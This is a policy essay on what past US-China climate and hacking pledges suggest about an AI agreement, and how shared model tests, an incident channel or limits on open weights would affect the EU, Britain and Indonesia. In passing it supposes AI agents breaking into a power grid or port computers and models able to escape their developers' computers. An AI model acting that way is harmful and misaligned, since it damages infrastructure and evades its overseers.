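American officials later concluded that China had broken the promise. In November 2018, a senior NSA official said China was well outside the agreement, and the US Trade Representative reported that Chinese hacking of American companies had continued. The following month, the Justice Department charged two men with working with China's Ministry of State Security to steal business secrets. Prosecutors said the men's group had broken into companies that manage other firms' computers, which gave it access to clients in at least a dozen countries. China denied the accusations, and neither man has stood trial.

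The ministry is a civilian intelligence agency, while the officers charged in 2014 belonged to the military. This gives some support to the reorganization theory, since China may have moved the work to more skilled hackers instead of giving it up. Beijing also had less to gain by holding back by 2018, when Trump was imposing tariffs on China, partly over the theft of technology. A later briefing note to G20 leaders, *State-sponsored economic cyberespionage and the risk to nations’ prosperity*, concludes that the threat had become "more significant than ever".

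The copied wording was still useful because it let Britain accuse China of breaking its word, as well as condemn the hacking. When the United States announced the charges in December 2018, the British government said that the hacking went against China's promises to Britain and the G20. The accusation does not seem to have changed China's conduct.

### What this means for an AI agreement

Other governments could easily adopt the language of both agreements. A G20 government that did not steal trade secrets had nothing to change, and each country set its own target under the Paris Agreement. If Washington and Beijing published a short norm, for example that developers should test models for dangerous hacking skills before release, it could probably spread just as fast. They would need a different forum, though, since the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI.

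Whether the two governments kept their promises depended partly on who could see a breach. Commercial hackers work in secret, and investigators needed years to build a public case. A company that secretly skipped a safety test could be just as hard to catch, and the 2026 distillation charges also rest on private logs. Emissions are much easier to see, but the United States still left the Paris Agreement openly, and nobody could make it stay. An AI agreement that depends only on a president's promise would have the same weakness. Congress could make it more durable by writing the testing requirement into law.

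Neither case shows whether the two countries would hold back a technology that both consider vital to their military power. The climate pledges let each country choose its own pace, and the hacking promise banned something the United States said it didn't do. The two governments also never had to agree on a technical test or decide what should happen to a product that failed it. The same two presidents made both agreements within eleven months, so the agreements are little evidence of what Trump would agree to or what his successor would keep.

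## How other countries are affected and what say they have

Other governments could copy some AI agreements as easily as the language on climate and hacking, but some would harm countries that took no part in the talks. If the US and China restricted powerful open-weight models, a hospital in Surabaya that relies on one might never get a newer version.

So far the two governments have agreed only on the incident channel. They might later agree on a shared pre-release test, or a limit on publishing the weights of models that score above a threshold. These measures would affect the European Union, Britain and Indonesia differently.

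### The European Union

The EU has few frontier developers, but it has a large market and binding rules for general-purpose models. Under its AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks if training a model takes more than 10^25 computing operations, because the law presumes that such a model poses a "systemic risk". The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These rules have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. But the EU postponed the act's obligations for high-risk uses of AI by 16 months, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

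A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply. It covers cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, so it overlaps heavily with what American and Chinese testers look for. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but no Chinese developer was on the list of signatories that the Commission published in August 2025.

A shared US-China test could help the Commission, which requires tests but doesn't prescribe which one. Chinese developers that ignored the European code might take a test their own government had approved. But the test might be too lenient. A model that scored just below the American-Chinese threshold could still worry European officials, but its developer could point out that it had passed a test backed by two governments. Washington might back the developer, since it has been using tariffs and other measures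 to press the EU to ease its digital rules, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026).

Through the incident channel, China could learn of an incident before the EU does. Under the European code, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. If an American company's AI agent got into a European power grid and a Chinese cloud provider on the same night, and the channel had a one-hour deadline, Beijing could know almost two days before Brussels was entitled to a report. European intelligence agencies would probably hear from Washington sooner, but only if Washington chose to tell them.

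A US-China agreement to limit open releases would hurt European companies that build on Chinese models. But it could benefit Mistral, a French developer that publishes many of its models' weights and would not be bound by the agreement. The US and China would then need the EU's help to close this loophole, and the EU could ask for something in return.

The EU's strongest legal tool is a fine of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €30 billion would risk a fine of €900 million, while one with a turnover of €300 million would risk €15 million. The smaller company might also earn almost nothing in Europe because it gives its model away. The Commission can also order a model off the market, but it can't retrieve copies that people have downloaded. The EU therefore has much more leverage over American companies than over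 the Chinese companies that a shared test would most help to reach.

### Britain

Britain has better testers than almost any other country, but UK AISI needs developers' cooperation to see unreleased models. A shared US-China test would probably suit the institute. CAISI already uses UK AISI's toolkit, and the two institutes have tested Chinese models together, so the standard might include British researchers' work even if they don't attend the talks.

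Other countries could also lose access to some US testing work. If China agreed to exchange test results only on condition that neither side passed them on, CAISI might have to withhold some of its work from Britain, its closest partner. Britain should want the United States to refuse such a condition, or at least to exempt the test methods.

The incident channel would matter less to Britain than to most countries, since Washington told Britain's cybersecurity agency about the cryptographic weaknesses through classified channels. But Washington's restrictions on Anthropic's models in June still affected British customers.

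A limit on open releases would make it harder for Britain to see what Chinese developers can do. UK AISI can download Kimi K3 and test it without permission. If Moonshot stopped publishing its weights, British testers would have to negotiate access with the company or test the model through a public service with the safeguards on. Britain might well support the limit anyway, because it would gain some protection from criminals who use such models, but it would want access for testers written into the rule.

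Britain can only persuade, and its strongest asset may be its record as a host. In November 2023, the United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks at a British summit, along with 26 other countries and the EU. China probably wouldn't see Britain as neutral now, after Britain's joint work with CAISI, but it might accept British tests that Chinese laboratories could rerun.

### Indonesia

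Chinese models appeal to Indonesian companies because they cost little or nothing and the companies can adapt them to Indonesian, though nobody has published a reliable count of how much Indonesian software runs on them. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) notes that developers worldwide increasingly build on Chinese models, and that Chinese tools and cloud services may spread with them. In November 2025, AI Singapore, a government-backed program, released a version of its Southeast Asian language model built on Alibaba's Qwen.

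Indonesia would get a shared US-China test almost for free. A hospital in Surabaya could check whether a model had passed before installing it. But the result would apply only to the original model, in the languages the testers used. In joint exercises, testers have found that safeguards work less well in some languages than in others. American researchers also showed in 2023 that adapting a model can weaken its safeguards, even if the new training data is harmless. The hospital would still need somebody to test its adapted version in Indonesian, and few countries at Indonesia's income level have an institute that could do so.

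The incident channel would not directly benefit Indonesia. If an agent running on a Chinese model broke into an Indonesian port's computers, China would not have to warn Indonesia, nor would the United States if the model were American. Indonesia might learn the cause weeks later from a company's blog post.

The limit on open releases would hurt Indonesia most. The hospital could keep its current model, but later versions would be available only as services on a foreign company's servers. The hospital would have to pay for each use and send patient records abroad, or go without the newer models. It could also lose the service overnight, as Anthropic's customers did in June. The limit would also have some benefit, because Indonesian hospitals are as exposed to hackers as any others and probably less able to recover.

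Indonesia has more leverage than most countries in its position. It has over 280 million people, a seat in the G20 and founding membership of WAICO, and it buys from both the US and China. It can't stop the two countries from agreeing, but it could refuse to enforce their limit and let local companies host whatever models they could find. That would make it a convenient base for the users the limit was meant to exclude. Carrying out this threat would be unattractive, but it gives Indonesia a reason to ask for guaranteed access to hosted models, much as countries without nuclear weapons demanded help with nuclear energy in 1968.

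### Where other governments have a voice

| Body | Members in late 2026 | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| **UN scientific panel** | 40 experts from all UN regions | Publish annual reports, without policy recommendations so far |
| **UN Global Dialogue** | All 193 UN members | Discuss; it makes no rules |
| **Network of AI safety institutes** | Ten founders, including the US, Britain, the EU, Singapore and Kenya, but not China | Compare and develop test methods |
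| **G20** | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Agree on nonbinding principles |
| **WAICO** | 38 founding members, led by China | Align technical standards, once it is running |
| **Pax Silica** | 25 signatories in August, led by the US | Coordinate supply chains under a nonbinding declaration |

The UN is the only one of these forums where every country has a seat. El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first meeting of its Global Dialogue, in Geneva on July 6 and 7. The organizers had received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments ranked help with building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first, according to Tanner and colleagues. A shared US-China test might therefore seem less urgent to many governments than computers and training. Washington and Beijing would have a better chance of spreading the test if they also offered some of both.

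The scientific panel presented its first report at the same meeting. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, chose not to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicize the evidence. That restraint makes the panel a plausible place to compare American and Chinese test methods, though it has no laboratory of its own. The panel has a three-year mandate, but the Dialogue has permission to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027. Any US-China text would have to be ready by then to be discussed there.

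The safety institutes, by contrast, have the technical skill to judge a test, but Kenya was the only African country among the founders, and Indonesia was not a founder. Participants in a July discussion summarized by Tanner and colleagues wanted independent evaluators in addition to the government institutes. That month, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, invited organizations worldwide to pool their tests and benchmarks. Neither proposal yet gives smaller countries a vote on what the tests measure.

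The United States has used its G20 presidency to promote lighter regulation. Ministers endorsed its Carolina Principles in Chapel Hill on September 2, with support from China and Russia, and leaders are due to adopt them in Florida in mid-December. The G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* tells governments to use existing sector rules "where appropriate", to aim new regulation at problems those rules can't handle, and to consider the downsides of delaying useful technology. That is milder than the description in Bloomberg's report, carried by The Star, which says the principles call on countries to avoid creating new AI regulators.

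A test for frontier models could fit within that, because no existing sector's regulator checks whether a model can break out of its developer's computers, and the principles also favor standards that set a result and leave the method open. But the ministers were not trying to build a common rule. Kratsios said that adopting the principles did not mean harmonizing legal systems or standardizing regulators (Gökkoyun, 2026, *ABD'den G20 üyelerine teknolojide "ortak ilke" çağrısı*). The ministers' accompanying statement (G20, 2026) affirms that consumers will decide which models best meet their needs "through free market competition", but consumers cannot judge whether a model would help a stranger make a pathogen.

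China agreed to these principles while continuing to argue that the UN should be the main channel for AI standards. Its vice commerce minister, Jiang Chenghua, made that argument at the same meeting and called open source an effective way to narrow the digital divide, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026). Beijing could support the principles without giving up much because they leave each country's policy to its own government.

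American officials described the endorsement as unanimous. But Trump had said in November 2025 that he would not invite South Africa to this year's G20. If he kept to that, the only African country with its own seat had no say, although the African Union is also a member.

### WAICO and Pax Silica

Washington and Beijing have also been gathering partners separately. Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16. They included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. No major Western democracy signed.

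WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental organization outside the UN system. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body for post-Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as aligning technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open source. If China wanted other countries to adopt a test it had agreed on with Washington, WAICO would be the obvious place to start. But its commitment to open source could make it the place where members objected most strongly to a limit on open releases.

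WAICO has attracted members but done little so far. It had 38 founding members by November, when China became the first of them to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Xi has promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). That is 1,000 places a year for countries with most of the world's population, so the training won't produce many testing institutes by itself.

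Seven countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, founded the Pax Silica supply-chain initiative in December 2025, and it had 25 signatories by August, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). India joined in February and the EU in June. Members promise to cooperate on minerals, chips, energy and data centers, and to depend less on suppliers they don't trust. In November, India, the United States and eight other countries signed a further declaration on protecting AI supply chains (Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026)).

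The group also has a view on regulation. In June, 35 countries signed a separate statement on AI that MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict rules. Jacob Helberg, the American official behind Pax Silica, thinks UN efforts to promote "digital sovereignty" risk "synchronized mediocrity", according to Startmag's *All about Pax Silica, the American anti-China alliance for artificial intelligence*. He would presumably be reluctant to promote a common safety test.

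One of its projects might still help with verification. The State Department is funding a system to track shipments of chips and minerals, starting with a pilot in Panama's ports. The system is meant to speed up customs checks, but inspectors counting AI chips would need similar records.

Kazakhstan belongs to both WAICO and Pax Silica. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that its president told the Shanghai conference WAICO could become a leading international institution. Kazakhstan had joined Pax Silica three weeks earlier. Membership of either group seems to require little, and a country with minerals to sell has good reason to take what both sides offer. Working with both would become harder if they attached conflicting safety rules to their chips and models, because Kazakhstan would then have to test everything twice or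 choose between them.

### The two UN resolutions of 2024

The United States and China have both shaped global texts on AI before, through the UN General Assembly. In March 2024, the Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI without a vote. The United States had drafted it, and more than 120 countries sponsored it, including China. In July, with American support, the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, also without a vote.

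Each text contained something the other side could have resisted. The American text encouraged countries to find and reduce risks before anyone deploys an AI system, including through testing that works across borders. The Chinese text called for a fair and "non-discriminatory business environment", which Beijing could easily quote against American chip controls. Both sides could accept these provisions because General Assembly resolutions don't bind anyone, and both texts left out military uses.

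The resolutions changed little in either country. The United States tightened its chip controls again that December, and two years later neither government has published a test that the other accepts. The resolutions did help at the UN, where governments agreed that September to create the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, and set out the details in August 2025, again without a vote. China also started a group of countries at the UN to promote its resolution, and many of the same themes reappear in WAICO.

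But the American position changed with the administration. In February 2026, the General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. Washington sent a White House adviser to speak in Geneva in July, so it is still taking part. The episode suggests that joint American and Chinese support can win over almost every country within months, and that the resulting institutions can survive the loss of one sponsor. It provides much less evidence about whether anyone will follow the text.

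### Must the two agree first?

Singer and the essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations both call for the United States and China to agree on basic rules first, which other countries can then build on. The case for this order is strong for a limit on the pace of development, because the two countries have most of the world's AI computing power. A limit agreed only by the other 191 UN members would barely slow frontier development.

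The argument is much weaker for testing, which didn't have to wait for a US-China agreement. The EU wrote its rules, Britain built its simulated networks, and ten governments started comparing methods before Bessent and He Lifeng had discussed AI. An agreement would make these efforts more useful.

Critics of a two-country agreement worry about what it would contain. At the UN Security Council in September, Pakistan, a founder of WAICO, warned that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg reads this as aimed at chip controls or at rules that would favor a few top models over open ones. Chen Xia, the Shandong columnist, accuses Washington of seeking global rules that would keep other nations permanently behind, according to Asia Times. Critics can also point to Bessent's remarks in May, quoted by Fudan University, about putting "U.S. best practices and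 U.S. values" into AI models and rolling them out to the world.

Cai's fear of a closed club, which she raised in May, applies to Beijing too. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said at WAICO's launch that AI can't be governed by "a handful of countries or a handful of companies", but China had proposed the organization, would host it and plainly expected to lead it. Indonesia may have more say in WAICO than in the SI Dialogue, where it has none, but nobody yet knows how WAICO will make decisions that China dislikes.

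Some of the criticism in Europe is about Europe's own conduct. Verfassungsblog's *Binding Without Debating* (2026) criticizes the EU for joining Pax Silica without a debate in the European Parliament or a published impact assessment. A government can take part in international talks without giving its public a say in the position it takes. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told Bloomberg that governments should prepare together for threats such as rogue models, but admitted that it isn't easy for so many countries to agree.

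One objection is that the rules would protect the companies that help write them. Roytburg points out that a few well-funded companies could most easily meet the demands for extensive testing and verification that OpenAI and Anthropic support. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face told the Security Council that concentration of control is a bigger risk than powerful AI. But the tests themselves can be fairly cheap. Ten attempts at one test, The Last Ones, use at most a billion tokens, which would cost $10,000 at an illustrative price of $10 per million. Studies with volunteers, secure buildings and staff cost far more. A rule could require these more expensive measures only of developers whose models did well on the cheap tests, which would spare most small companies.

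How much say other countries should have depends on what the agreement would take from them. The US and China need no one's permission to warn each other about accidents, and other countries are free to use or ignore a published test method. A limit on open releases, by contrast, would remove something that people in Indonesia and elsewhere already rely on. Washington and Beijing could still have good reasons for such a limit, particularly to reduce biological risks, but they would need to consult the countries that lose by it and offer them a substitute. Otherwise those countries would have little reason to help enforce it.

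### What middle powers could do together

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, argued at Davos in January 2026 that middle powers should act together, and said that on AI they shouldn't have to choose "between hegemons and hyperscalers". Some European researchers have proposed a joint public laboratory modeled on CERN, the particle physics center near Geneva. The laboratory would give its members their own models and experts, but it would need many billions of euros and several years to get near the frontier, and would probably run on American chips.

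Middle powers control some things the United States and China need. The United States depends on chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML, as Startmag points out, and South Korea makes much of the world's advanced memory. These are hard to use as threats because ASML's machines contain American parts, so Washington can also restrict their sale, and both the Netherlands and South Korea rely on the United States for defense. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* adds that Europe's lack of a cohesive semiconductor policy weakens its bargaining position.

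Joint purchasing looks more practical. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Brazil could agree that their governments would buy only AI services whose underlying model had passed a published test. They could base the first version of the test on methods their institutes already share. American and Chinese developers would want to pass, and negotiators from the two countries would have a working text to start from. The buyers could agree to adopt a later US-China version in exchange for tests in more languages, a contact point on the incident channel and a promise of continued access to models if developers stopped releasing them openly.

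The Center for American Progress gives other countries a role mainly if the two governments fail to engage. It suggests that these countries keep the discussion going with companies and civil society, as scientists and climate campaigners did when major powers lost interest. But other countries have the most influence before Washington and Beijing settle on a text, and waiting for failure would waste that period. American pressure is the harder problem. Most of these buyers are in Pax Silica, several have signed its statement against strict regulation, and all would have to decide whether a testing requirement was worth a dispute with the country that supplies their chips.
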